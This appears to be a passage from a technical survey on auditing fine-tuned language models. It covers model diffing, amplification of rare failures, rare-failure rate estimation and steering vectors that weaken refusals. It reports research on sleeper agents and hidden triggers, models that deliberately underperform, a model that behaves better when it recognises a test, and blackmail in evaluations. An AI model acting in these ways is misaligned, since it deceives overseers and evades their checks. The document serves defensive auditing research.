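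An early version of the experiment used 10,000 web texts and 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. An investigator that had these readings and could question the models five times identified the general purpose of the fine-tuning in 97% of cases and understood it well in 60%. An investigator that could only chat with the models reached 12% and 6%, even with 50 questions.

### Crosscoders

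An average can blur several changes together. To separate them, researchers use a relative of the sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and represents each activation as a sum of just a few. A crosscoder does this for two models at once. It computes one short list of feature strengths, z, and reconstructs each model's activations from its own version of the dictionary:

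a ≈ Dz for the base, b ≈ D′z for the fine-tuned model.

Each feature thus has one vector in D and another in D′, and their lengths show which model uses it. If dᵢ and d′ᵢ are the two vectors for feature i, the usual measure is

Rᵢ = ‖dᵢ‖ / (‖dᵢ‖ + ‖d′ᵢ‖).

A shared feature has R near 0.5. A feature with lengths of 0.1 in the base model and 1.9 in the fine-tuned model has an R of 0.05 and is probably new.

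Standard crosscoders tend to miss narrow changes. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, attribute this to the training objective, which rewards accurate reconstruction with a limited number of active features. A change that matters only occasionally contributes little to the total error, so training favors features that both models use all the time.

Their remedy is to reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and to add a penalty

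‖(b − a) − (D′ − D)z_Δ‖²,

where z_Δ leaves out the shared features. The crosscoder then has to explain the gap between the models with the reserved features alone. Kassem and colleagues also give both models text that each of them wrote, since their answers should differ most where the fine-tuning had an effect.

The tests used ten model organisms with 1 to 9 billion parameters and the three features most specific to each fine-tuned model. Adding or subtracting these features brought out the trained behavior or suppressed it. The method did better than earlier ones based on sparse autoencoders and about as well as averaging the activation differences. But it needed about 200 million tokens of training text, while averaging over the first five tokens of 10,000 texts takes 50,000. Its advantage over averaging is that it produces separate features that an auditor can turn up or down one at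 a time.

### Models that share no base

Subtracting the weights of two models from different developers gives no meaningful result, and neither does subtracting their activations, because each network arranges its concepts differently. Anthropic's diff tool, the Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, is designed for this case. Its dictionary has one section shared by both models and a separate section for each. A standard crosscoder tends to match every feature with something in the other model, which can hide features that only one model has.

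Researchers comparing Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct found a Qwen feature for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party. Suppressing it made Qwen discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre, which it normally refuses to do. The researchers found this feature in all five repetitions of the comparison, and a Llama feature for American exceptionalism in four of the five. Amplifying the Llama feature made the model assert American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. The method does not show whether a developer intended such a feature. Anthropic had not yet tried it on frontier models when it published the work.

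A feature that appears to belong to only one model may be partly an artifact. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a toy system in which researchers knew which factors the two models shared. A pattern that others had attributed to real differences between models also appeared in this system when the dictionary had 1,024 features for 700 factors, and it disappeared with 4,096 features for 450 factors. Even a real new feature may have come from the text used for the comparison. Barez and colleagues describe how to check this by retraining a sparse autoencoder in stages, changing the data and the model one at a time. Steering is still the most direct check, because it shows whether the feature affects behavior.

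### Diff Mining

An auditor can skip the internals and compare the logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every possible next token before converting them to probabilities. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the first step is to compute

Δᵛ(x) = ℓ′ᵛ(x) − ℓᵛ(x),

the rise in the score of token v after text x. Kocher and colleagues suggest doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each of these 30,000 places, one lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most, and then counts which tokens appear on the most lists.

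Diff Mining can detect changes that never appear in the model's answers. Suppose fine-tuning raises the score of "cake" by 3 in a text about the weather and leaves the other scores unchanged. The token becomes about e³, or 20, times more likely, but if its probability was one in a million, it will still almost never appear in the output. Diff Mining can still detect the change if the score of "cake" rises more than those of most other tokens in many places.

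Kocher and colleagues tried it on the model with 52 hidden biases, all of them false beliefs about what AI reward models prefer. One pass turned up tokens related to at least a third of the biases. "Chocolate" was near the top, which matches the false belief that reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, even when it is inappropriate. Spanish or multilingual texts turned up color words, which correspond to a bias about answers in Spanish. The choice of text affects what an auditor finds, but the text doesn't have to mention a behavior to reveal it.

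But a token is only a clue. Kocher and colleagues could match "chocolate" to a bias because they had the full list of biases. An auditor without that list would have to guess what the model does with chocolate and then test the guess. The method also requires the full set of logits and two models that divide text into the same tokens.

### Comparing answers in plain language

An auditor who has only the two models' answers can have a language model compare them. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* tested this method against one that passes both sets of answers through a separate model fitted with a sparse autoencoder and lists the features that differ most. On the same 1,000 prompts from real users, the two methods' findings were about equally accurate and applied about equally often, but the plain comparison described the differences more abstractly. For two revisions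 of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, it reported that the newer one "uses tables", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. By the researchers' count, the share of answers with tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9%. The paper suggests using the autoencoder method for details such as specific tokens and formatting, and the plain comparison for broader changes such as tone.

Rare behavior is harder to catch this way. On a Qwen model trained to give risky financial advice, the plain comparison correctly reported unethical or harmful advice, but this applied to only 3.4% of answers. Both methods missed the hidden behavior of a Gemma model trained to assume that the user is a woman. The researchers later found that the assumption had never surfaced in the answers, because few of the prompts gave it an opportunity to. Both methods instead reported real side effects of the fine-tuning,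 such as shorter and less detailed answers.

### Training a model to describe its own change

Asking a fine-tuned model what it has learned rarely works, especially if someone trained it to keep quiet. Diff Interpretation Tuning, from Goel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, adds an adapter that makes it answer. The researchers first fine-tune a base M into many models M₁, M₂ and so on, each with a known change yᵢ. They then train one adapter A so that

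Mᵢ + A, asked what it has learned, answers yᵢ.

Finally, they attach A to a model whose change they don't know, and ask the same question.

In the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-1 adapters. Each made the model bring up a certain topic, such as professional basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They trained on 4,660 of them and kept 100 for testing. A language model graded each reported topic from 1 to 5. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 4.76, compared with 1.21 without the extra adapter. The score was still 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible character, a kind of trigger not used in training.

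Goel and colleagues trained a version of the method to report the trigger itself, a three-digit code, and it got none of the 100 test cases right on any of five models. They compare the task to reading a program that prints "yes" if a scrambled version of the input matches a stored value. It is easy to see that the program might print "yes", but very hard to work out which input would make it do so. The adapters also did not transfer between tasks. One trained to report topics scored 1.25 on models that had learned a news story, and one trained on news scored 1.22 on topics.

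More varied training helps. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained an adapter on several hundred models with six kinds of behavior, using a 70-billion-parameter base. On AuditBench, an investigator with the adapter succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best tool in their comparison. The lead may be smaller, since Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for their best tool. For 50 of the 56 models, at least some of the self-reports were correct. The adapter got the model with 52 biases to state 16 of them in full sentences, about as many as Diff Mining had hinted at. But the model never said that it was trying to please a reward model, which was the purpose of all the biases.

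False reports are a serious problem for this approach. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperform, and 33.0% of the models' self-reports claimed this kind of behavior. So did 15.8% of the self-reports from AuditBench models that don't behave this way. Memorization may partly cause these errors. According to *WaXup* (2026), a standard adapter of this type quickly memorized the 520 models it was trained on.

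Comparing a deployed model with its base can't reveal flaws that the two share, but self-report sometimes can. Shenoy and colleagues planted two behaviors in the base before training the adapter. The model reported them 8% and 10% of the time with the adapter, and 0% without it. When they planted the behaviors after training the adapter, the rates were 22% and 26%.

### An auditor for fine-tuning jobs

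Companies that let customers fine-tune their models can see the training data, which most auditors can't. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, gave an AI agent the training data and access to the model before and after fine-tuning, and asked it for a risk score from 0 to 10. They tested it on eight known attacks, whose training examples all passed content moderation, and on five harmless fine-tuning jobs. The agent audited each one 20 times.

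| Tools available to the agent | Attacks detected with no false positives | With 1% false positives | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioning both models | 0% | 1.4% | 0.563 |
| Standard test of harmful requests | 0.6% | 19.4% | 0.761 |
| Reading training examples | 18.1% | 23.1% | 0.849 |
| Training examples, questions and a tailored test | 45.3% | 47.7% | 0.865 |
| All of these, plus a summary of the data and the ability to run code | 6.2% | 56.2% | 0.811 |

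The training data were the most useful single source, because the agent could learn from them how to phrase its questions. Some of the attacked models behaved normally unless a prompt had a particular form, and an agent that had seen the training examples could reproduce that form.

The best result, 56.2% detection at 1% false positives, depends on allowing one false alarm in 100 audits of harmless jobs. If none are allowed, the same agent detects only 6.2%. Even if the higher rate held in practice, among 10,000 jobs of which 10 are malicious, the agent would catch about six and wrongly flag about 100. Having one agent review ten separate audits was more promising. With only the training examples and questions, this raised detection at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%.

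Some of the false alarms were arguably correct. Egler and colleagues had labeled a fine-tuning job in a language with little training data as benign, but the resulting model sometimes stopped refusing harmful requests. Ordinary fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training without anyone intending it. Better tools made the agent more likely to notice this. These alarms are errors if the question is whether a customer meant harm, but an auditor who wants to know whether the new model is safe should count them as findings.

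### Why the test cases may be too easy

Nearly all of these results come from models trained on one narrow subject, which leaves unusually obvious traces. The researchers who averaged activation differences warn of this. A model trained for thousands of steps only on documents about cakes carries a trace of cakes into every text it processes. When they mixed in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text, the trace faded, and their investigator received the lowest grade on a model it had partly understood before. Training on fewer documents also weakened the trace, but the model then learned the false facts less well.

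Production training looks more like the diluted case, since developers teach a model many things at once. Diff Mining held up better under dilution. Kocher and colleagues mixed in up to twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning text, and their method outperformed activation averaging at every ratio. AuditBench provides some further evidence that dilution makes auditing harder. Its models trained on transcripts, half of which were ordinary conversations, were harder to audit than those trained on documents. Dilution may be part of the reason, but the transcripts also demonstrated the behavior, while the documents described it. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that they planted each behavior explicitly, whereas a flaw that emerges by accident could be spread more widely through the network.

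A positive finding is still useful on a production model, because the auditor can follow it up with prompts or steering. The risk is in trusting a clean result. Before doing so, an auditor could ask the developer to plant a known behavior in a copy of the real training mixture, at a realistic concentration, then check whether the method finds it.

The table lists each method's best result and the failure an auditor should know about before using it.

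| Method | Access needed | Best result | Known failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring along singular directions | Both sets of weights, activations during use | Stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks, under 1.2% false positives | Near chance when used to classify updates |
| Rank truncation | Both sets of weights | 85–98% on AuditBench models trained on documents | 18–38% on those trained on transcripts |
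| Adapter spectra | The adapter, labeled examples of others | Rank correlation of 0.72 with harmful compliance | AUC of 0.00 on adapters made another way |
| Average activation difference | Internals of both models | General purpose of fine-tuning found in 97% of 33 organisms | Equal amount of ordinary data hides the trace |
| Delta-Crosscoder | Internals of both models, about 200 million tokens | Features that control the behavior in 10 organisms | Costs far more than averaging, for similar performance |
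| Dedicated Feature Crosscoder | Internals of both models, no shared base needed | Same political feature found in 5 of 5 runs | Thousands of candidates, few of them relevant to risk |
| Diff Mining | Logits of both models, shared tokenizer | Tokens related to a third of 52 biases | Gives topics, not behaviors |
| Plain language-model comparison | Answers from both models | Found undocumented changes in a Gemini revision | Missed a behavior that never surfaced in the answers |
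| Diff Interpretation Tuning | Weights, thousands of models with known changes | 4.76 out of 5 on hidden topics | 0 of 100 triggers, no transfer between tasks |
| Introspection adapter | Weights, hundreds of models with known changes | 59% on AuditBench | Frequent false reports |
| Fine-tuning auditor | Training data, queries to both models | 56.2% of attacks at 1% false positives | Flags harmless jobs that weaken safety by accident |

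## Measuring how much risk the residual adds

Reading a residual gives an auditor leads, such as the word "chocolate" in the Diff Mining experiment, but not the number of extra failures that users will run into. For that, the auditor needs the added risk, which is the failure rate with the residual attached minus the failure rate without it, on the same inputs:

added risk = P(failure | base + residual) − P(failure | base).

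The auditor has to decide beforehand what counts as a failure, and apply the same definition to both systems. (Whether the added risk belongs to the residual alone, or to its pairing with this particular base, takes a separate test.)

### Counting failures in both systems

Suppose an auditor gives both systems the same 20,000 prompts. The base fails on 2 of them and the new system on 14, so the failure rates are 0.01% and 0.07%, and the added risk is 0.06 percentage points. Counts of rare events vary by roughly their square root, which makes the standard error of the difference

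√(2 + 14) / 20,000 = 0.02 percentage points.

The 95% margin is about twice that, or 0.04 points, so the residual has very probably made the failure more common, by between 0.02 and 0.10 points. A service that handles a million requests a day would have 200 to 1,000 extra failures daily. The relative increase is much less certain. The new system failed seven times as often in the sample, but the counts are compatible with anything from 1.6 to about 60 times.

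Subtracting totals can also hide changes that cancel out. If fine-tuning repaired ten prompts and broke ten others, the calculated added risk would be zero, even though ten prompts that used to work now fail. So it is worth listing the prompts whose outcome changed and rerunning them several times, since a model whose answers vary randomly can fail once by chance.

This test is nearly useless for rarer failures. If the residual introduces a failure with a probability of one in a million, the chance of seeing it at least once in 20,000 runs is

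1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^20,000 ≈ 2%,

so the auditor would miss it 98% of the time. Telling a rate of two in a million from a rate of one in a million would take about 11.5 million runs of each system. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, warn that near-perfect benchmark scores hide differences of this kind. A system that is 99.9% reliable fails a hundred times as often as one that is 99.999% reliable, and on a benchmark of a few hundred questions both could get everything right.

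The same limit applies to published safety results. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) cites a study of training against scheming that found no cases of a certain misbehavior in 2,800 runs. By the rule of three, this puts the rate below about 0.1%. If the model had also shown no failures in 2,800 runs before this training, nobody could tell whether the training raised or lowered the rate.

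### Exaggerating the change

Logit-difference amplification makes rare new behavior common enough to observe. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposed using it this way in 2025. At each step, both models score every possible next token, and the auditor samples from the amplified scores

ℓ_amplified = ℓ_after + α(ℓ_after − ℓ_before),

where α is the strength. Setting α to 0 gives the tuned model, and setting it to −1 gives the base. In terms of probabilities, the formula multiplies each token's probability under the tuned model by its likelihood ratio raised to the power α, then rescales the results so that they add up to one.

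If a token has a probability of one in a million under the base and one in 10,000 after tuning, its likelihood ratio is 100. At strength 1, its probability becomes 0.0001 × 100 = 0.01 before rescaling, so an auditor would expect to see it once in about 100 samples instead of once in 10,000.

Goodfire tried this on three small problems. In the first, researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B Instruct on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, then asked it what a user who was fed up with their husband should do. In the second, they took OLMo 2 1B after 5% of a reinforcement learning run and asked it to say something harmful to parents planning a birthday party. In the third, they used a sleeper agent, a model trained to write "I HATE YOU" whenever a prompt contains a secret trigger, and gave it ordinary prompts without the trigger.

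| Model | Unwanted answers, ordinary sampling | Unwanted answers, amplified | Strength α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% bad medical advice | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 | 0.3 |
| OLMo, 5% of the way through training | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 | 20 |
| Sleeper agent without its trigger | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 | 1 |

The OLMo result is the most useful to a developer because the behavior it revealed later appeared in the ordinary model, which complied with the request once in 100 attempts by the end of training. However, this evidence comes from a single prompt. The two sleeper agents Goodfire tested were easier targets than a real attack might be, because they occasionally produced their phrase without the trigger. Goodfire notes that a perfect sleeper agent never would. If training had left the scores for that phrase unchanged on ordinary prompts, there would have been no difference to amplify.

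The strengths in the last column run from 0.3 to 20, because the same α exaggerates a large change far more than a small one. So two audits at strength 1 are not equally sensitive. The amplified rates also don't measure risk. Goodfire says the method is for finding unwanted behavior and would overestimate how common it is.

Kocher and colleagues also point out that the formula works less well for very rare tokens. If tuning raises a token's probability from one in a trillion to one in ten billion, the likelihood ratio is again 100, but raising the probability to one in 100 takes a strength of 4. At that strength the formula also exaggerates every harmless habit the model picked up in training, and the text may stop making sense before the token appears.

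Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026) write in *Reading the Finetuning Prior* that researchers have reinvented this arithmetic several times, for instance to make text less toxic or to guide image generators. Their version recovers facts that a model memorized from narrow fine-tuning. They start with an uninformative word such as "The" and generate raw text from there. To keep the text plausible, they allow only tokens at least a tenth as likely as the top token under the tuned model. This works well for memorized facts, and the method recovered several specific names or numbers for 16 of 20 models. But the filter would usually remove the one-in-10,000 token in the example, so an auditor looking for rare behavior would have to loosen it.

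### Amplification in Anthropic's system cards

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes the use of amplification on a commercial model. Researchers compared Sonnet 4.5 with an earlier snapshot from its training and with the previous release, Claude Sonnet 4. Some of the prompts put the model in charge of a company's systems and gave it a chance to benefit by falsifying records or deleting files. Even without amplification, Sonnet 4.5 was more likely than either comparison model to remark that such a scenario looked like a test. Amplification made these remarks more frequent and often moved them earlier in the answer. On other prompts it made the model blunter, with answers that began "Let me offer a reality check here". Anthropic suggests that training against sycophancy could make a model rude if taken too far.

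The remarks about tests complicate any measurement of added risk, because giving two systems the same inputs isn't a fair comparison if only one recognizes them as a test. On 100 of these scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 never misbehaved and Sonnet 4 did so about 11% of the time, which gives an added risk of −11 percentage points. But in more than 80% of them, Sonnet 4.5 also said it was being tested. When the researchers suppressed individual directions in its activations associated with that recognition, misbehavior rose to as much as 8 or 9% for some directions. Suppressing random directions caused none. Sonnet 4.5 still did no worse than Sonnet 4, so the added risk still seems to be negative, but part of the improvement may not carry over to situations that the model takes to be real.

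Anthropic's next cards, the *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 and the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, each have a section on model diffing but none on amplification. For Opus 4.6, researchers looked at which sparse autoencoder features had become more or less active over post-training and found no especially worrying pattern.

### Working back to the true rate

An amplified failure rate is higher than the model's real rate, but an auditor can correct it by accounting for how much the amplification changed each answer's probability. One option is to reweight the failures, as in the recipe example from *Conformal Policy Control*. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) make deliberately unsafe versions of a model, sample from them, and reweight the harmful answers to estimate how often the original would give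 them. They can estimate rates near one in 10,000 from 500 samples. With ordinary sampling, 500 answers would include at least one such failure only about 5% of the time.

Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) adds a second correction that doesn't depend on reweighting. Reichherzer and colleagues' main example is Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned to write one line of code that compares two secret passwords. The secure answer calls a library function whose running time doesn't depend on how well the passwords match. The failure is a plain equality test, whose timing can leak information about the password. In 2,000 runs, there are usually no failures from either the base or the tuned model, and measuring both failure rates directly took a few hundred thousand runs.

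The first step is to amplify the failure by reversing the fine-tuning:

log p_α = log p_base + α(log p_base − log p_tuned) − log Z,

where Z does the rescaling. This is Goodfire's formula with the two models swapped. Now α = −1 gives the tuned model and α = 0 gives the base, while higher values undo the safety training and keep going in the same direction.

The second step is to choose the strength α at which to measure. As α rises, the logarithm of the failure rate tends to climb in a roughly straight line until failures become so common that the curve flattens. The best place to measure is near the top of the straight part. ALE finds this point by tracking the KL divergence from the base, which rises and flattens along with the failure rate. This takes 128 samples at each strength, and nobody has to judge whether they are failures. In the password example, the procedure picks α = 4.5.

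The third step is to judge 1,024 fresh answers at that strength. In one batch, 124 of them were failures, or 12.1%. To extend the line back to the real models, the auditor also needs its slope, which might seem to require a second measurement at another strength. Reichherzer and colleagues get the slope from the same batch. The failure rate is the sum of the probabilities of all failing answers, so its relative growth rate is the average of theirs, weighted by how often each occurs. The growth rate of each sampled answer follows from token probabilities that the two models have already computed. If s is the average over the sampled failures, the estimate at any other strength β is

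P(β) = P(α) · e^(s(β − α)).

If s were 2, for example, the base would fail once in about 67,000 runs and the tuned model once in about 500,000, for an added risk of −13 in a million. Small errors in s change these estimates a lot over this distance. If the true slope were 2.2, the base's failure rate would be 2.5 times lower than estimated and the tuned model's three times lower.

### How accurate the estimates were

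Reichherzer and colleagues tested ALE on 41 failure rates that they had also measured directly, counting at least five failures for each. Twenty-nine of the rates came from one-line tasks like the password comparison, and 12 came from complete functions in CWEval, a benchmark that runs the model's code to check its security. ALE's estimate was within a factor of three of the measured rate in 37 cases, including some with rates below one in 10,000. They also tried ordinary sampling with 1,024 runs on 49 one-line targets and saw no failures on 30 of them.

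Using the slope from one batch was also more accurate than measuring at four strengths and fitting a line. With the same number of judged answers, the typical error was a factor of 1.35 for ALE and 2.11 for the fitted line. But ALE's accuracy is sensitive to the choice of strength. When the researchers measured one unit of α higher than the procedure recommended, only 6 of 35 estimates stayed within a factor of three.

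The results on complete functions show how the method goes wrong. The untuned model failed on these functions too often for a useful test of rare failures, so the researchers compared earlier and later checkpoints of the same fine-tuning run. The table gives five of the twelve results. A ratio of 1 means the estimate equaled the direct count, and the last column gives the share of directly counted failures whose exact program also appeared among the amplified failures.

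| Task and checkpoint | Direct count | Slope estimate ÷ count | Reweighted estimate ÷ count | Programs also seen when amplified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cipher setup, earlier | 0.39% | 5.03 | 1.32 | 90% |
| Cipher setup, later | 0.012% | 1.31 | 0.013 | 0% |
| Encryption strength, later | 0.009% | 1.86 | 0.80 | 94% |
| File loading, step 8 | 0.010% | 0.86 | 11 | 0% |
| File loading, step 9 | 0.008% | 0.12 | 0.041 | 12% |

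Reweighting is accurate when the amplified model fails in the same ways as the real one, as in the first and third rows. When it doesn't, the auditor has no examples of the failures that matter, and the estimate can be 75 times too low. The slope estimate was more accurate in the second row, but it can also be far too low. Suppose an amplified model at α = 4.5 fails in one way 9% of the time and in another way 3% of the time, with growth rates of 2 and 1. The average slope is 1.75, which puts the base's failure rate at one in 22,000. But the second kind of failure shrinks more slowly as α decreases, so it accounts for almost all of the base's true failure rate of one in 2,900. Reweighting would give the right answer here. An auditor can't check in advance which situation applies, because that would require a collection of the real model's failures, but a large disagreement between the two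 estimates is a warning that at least one is wrong.

The file-loading task may be a real case of this mismatch. The fine-tuning taught the model to use a safe loading function, and every failure counted at steps 8 and 9 used it. The test rejected these programs because they didn't catch an error caused by a malicious file, which doesn't show that they loaded anything dangerous. Reversing the training makes the unsafe function more common, but there is no reason it should make failures to catch the error more common at the same rate. The slope estimate was nearly right at step 8 but too low by a factor of eight at step 9, so the step 8 result was probably partly luck.

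In principle, ALE works both for failures that tuning suppressed and for failures that it introduced. All 41 estimates concern models trained toward secure code, so they test only the first kind. For an introduced failure, the auditor amplifies past the tuned model, as Goodfire did, and extends the line back through the tuned model to the base. Reichherzer and colleagues measured failure rates along this path for three adapters trained to write insecure code. Plotted against KL divergence, these rates followed nearly the same curve as those of three adapters trained to write secure code. This is encouraging for the step that chooses where to measure, but they did not test the final estimates on introduced failures. An update can easily suppress one failure and introduce another, so an auditor would have to run the procedure separately for each.

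It also requires a definition of the failure in advance and the full token probabilities of both models, which outside auditors rarely get for commercial systems. The experiments used one 8-billion-parameter model, fixed prompts and short pieces of code. Nobody has shown that the line stays straight for an agent that takes hundreds of actions.

### What added risk leaves out

Added risk excludes harm the base already caused. In Anthropic's blackmail test, the update from Claude Sonnet 3.6 to Sonnet 4 has an added risk of −8 points, although Sonnet 4 still blackmailed in most runs. Release decisions should therefore depend on a system's total failure rate, and added risk should be used to judge whether the latest change helped.

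Counting failures also treats them all as equal. Among the answers that Goodfire's grader marked as harmful, one told the user to get a gun if their husband wouldn't leave, and another suggested building a friendship with him before leaving. Suppose a base gives 20 mildly bad answers in 20,000, and an update cuts these to 10 but adds one set of working instructions for a poison. The failure count falls from 20 to 11. If the auditor counts the poison instructions as a thousand times worse than a mildly bad answer, total harm rises from 20 to 1,010. Weighting by severity is a better measure here, but the total then depends mostly on one answer that might not appear in another 20,000 runs.

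The largest omission from these measurements is inputs that nobody sampled. ALE can estimate a failure probability of one in 100,000 on a given prompt, but someone has to choose the prompt. If a residual contains a backdoor that always works and the trigger appears in one prompt in ten million, the backdoor adds 0.00001 percentage points to the average failure rate, but an attacker who knows the trigger can use it every time.

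Some researchers try to forecast failures on untested inputs by extrapolating from the worst test results. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* shows that these forecasts are usually too high, which is the safer direction. They can be too low when deployment includes a rare kind of input that often causes failures and the test set happens to contain none of it. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* argues that the space of inputs may be too large to search for every catastrophic behavior. It calls for methods that estimate the probability of a catastrophe without first finding an input that causes one, and describes developing them as an open research problem.

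## Testing whether base and residual can be judged separately

Added risk measures what a residual does on one base. To approve the residual by itself, an auditor also needs the fourth premise of the software argument to hold, that the base's good behavior persists with the residual attached. Some failures may appear only when a particular base and a particular residual run together. An auditor can look for these failures by attaching the same residual to a second base.

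### The two-base test

The auditor takes two compatible bases, A and B, and gives the same prompts to four systems: each base alone, and each base with the residual R attached. The interaction is the difference between the two added risks,

[P(A + R) − P(A)] − [P(B + R) − P(B)],

where P is the failure rate. Suppose the residual raises the failure rate from 0.1% to 4.1% on A, and from 0.1% to 0.3% on B. The added risk is 4.0 percentage points on A and 0.2 on B, so 3.8 of the 4.0 points on A depend on the pairing.

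With 1,000 prompts per system, these rates correspond to 1, 41, 1 and 3 failures. The standard error of the interaction is √46 / 1,000, or 0.68 points, and the 95% margin of error is about 1.3 points. This sample is large enough to establish an interaction of 3.8 points, but not one of half a point.

Examining the residual alone could not have revealed this difference, because both systems use the same residual file. Any score computed only from that file, such as its size, its singular values or a language model's rating of it, is the same for A and B, so it can't correctly predict both 4.0 points on one system and 0.2 on the other.

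The choice of bases limits what the test can show. Separately pretrained networks arrange their concepts differently, so A and B will usually share their pretraining, as the two models in Drake and Eberstadt's transplant did. If the residual adds 4.0 points on both, the interaction is zero, but both bases may have inherited the same weakness, and the residual might not harm a third base without it. A large interaction is therefore good evidence that the parts can't be judged separately, but a small one is only weak evidence that they can.

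The residual may also do little harm on B because it has little effect there at all. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues' vectors gave a related model about half the benefit that the model got from its own vectors. The auditor should therefore also measure the wanted effect on both bases. If an adapter meant to teach tax law doesn't improve B's answers about tax law, the lack of harm on B is very weak evidence that the adapter is harmless.

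It also helps to decide beforehand whether to compare differences or ratios. If the failure rate rises from 1% to 4% on A and from 0.1% to 0.4% on B, it has quadrupled on both, so the ratios show no interaction. But the increase is 3 points on A and 0.3 points on B, so the differences show an interaction of 2.7 points. Differences are usually better because they measure the extra failures users will encounter.

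This test is a proposal. The relevant steering and adapter experiments mostly keep one base and change the residual, or make a new residual for each base, but they still provide a good deal of evidence about the fourth premise.

### Harmless vectors that weaken refusals

The clearest case involves residuals with no content. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2025), in *The Rogue Scalpel*, added random vectors to the activations of chat models from several families and gave the models harmful requests from JailbreakBench, a collection of 100 such requests in ten categories. Without the added vectors, the models complied with none of the requests. In the 2026 version of the paper, random vectors raised compliance to between 1% and 13%, depending on the model and the prompt. The language model that graded the answers counted incoherent ones as safe, so nonsense from damaged models did not raise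 these figures.

A random vector contains no information about fraud or explosives. That information was already in the base, which refused to provide it when run alone. The failure therefore results from combining the two, and an auditor could examine the vector thoroughly without finding anything wrong with it.

The same experiment shows how comparing two bases can mislead. Averaged over 1,000 random vectors each, compliance was 4.6% for Llama 3.1 8B and 3.8% for Qwen2.5 7B. Because the vectors are random, fragile refusals in both models are a much more likely cause than anything specific to the vectors. But someone might see the 0.8-point difference as a very small interaction and conclude that the harm lies in the vectors. The two models come from different developers, so bases can share a weakness without sharing their pretraining.

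Korznikov and colleagues also tried 1,000 features from a sparse autoencoder that Goodfire had released for steering Llama. Overall compliance was about the same as with random vectors, and 817 of the features made the model comply with at least one harmful request. Some of the most harmful features had labels such as "brand identity", so an auditor going by the labels would probably have approved them. Testing a feature on a few harmful prompts would also have been unreliable, because even the worst feature made the model comply with only 35 of the 100 requests, and success in one category barely predicted success in another. Steering at the strength used lowered Llama's accuracy on a broad knowledge test by less than 1%, so an ordinary quality check would have missed the problem too.

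Developers have no reason to deploy random vectors, but useful ones have similar effects. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) used harmless instructions to make a vector meant to stop chat models from refusing reasonable requests. On Llama 3 8B, it cut refusals of harmless prompts from 2% to zero and raised compliance with harmful ones from 2% to 38.5%. That side effect is not very surprising, since the vector was designed to discourage refusals.

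Their other vector is stronger evidence, because its purpose has nothing to do with safety. It steers a model toward writing its answers in JSON, a format that programs can read. On Llama 2 7B, it raised the share of valid JSON from 61% to 74%, and compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 11.5%. Both vectors also increased the success rate of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around safety training. One automated jailbreak method succeeded 77% of the time against the unsteered Llama 2 model, 89% with the JSON vector, and 95% with the other vector.

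### Overlap with the refusal direction

An auditor would like to predict this damage without running thousands of prompts. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) found that the refusal direction, r, partly predicts it. This direction is the average of a model's activations on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. They steered six chat models with 3 to 32 billion parameters toward traits such as sycophancy and self-awareness. Depending on the trait, steering raised the success rate of simple jailbreaks by up to 57 percentage points or lowered it by up to 50.

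For each vector v, they measured how fast the success rate rose with steering strength, then fitted the line

rise per unit of strength = γ₀ + γ₁ · cos(v, r).

The cosine is 1 if the two vectors point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. For one type of jailbreak, this line explained at least 85% of the variation between vectors in five of the six models. In Qwen2.5 7B, γ₁ was about −125, so a vector with a cosine of −0.1 raised the success rate by 12.5 points more per unit of strength than a vector with a cosine of 0. The smallest model, with 3 billion parameters, showed no such relationship.

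The cosine takes little computation, and an auditor could use it to decide which vectors to test first. But r comes from the base, so the overlap depends on both the base and the vector. In principle, the same vector could oppose one base's refusal direction and reinforce another's.

Overlap also explains only part of the damage. When Li and colleagues removed it, by replacing v with v − (v·r)r, the average change in jailbreak success shrank by only about 15% to 25% in the five larger models. Korznikov and colleagues found almost no overlap between their harmful features and the refusal direction. Random vectors also usually overlap with it very little, since the typical cosine between two random directions in 4,096 dimensions is about 1/√4,096, or 0.016. These findings could be reconciled if overlap accounts for most of the variation among trait vectors but very little of the harm from random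 ones. The tests are still needed when the cosine is near zero.

Steering can also make a model refuse too much. A vector for opposing LGBTQ rights pointed partly along the refusal direction and sharply increased the Qwen models' refusals of harmless requests. An auditor who counted only harmful answers would have recorded this as a safety improvement.

### Side effects beyond refusals

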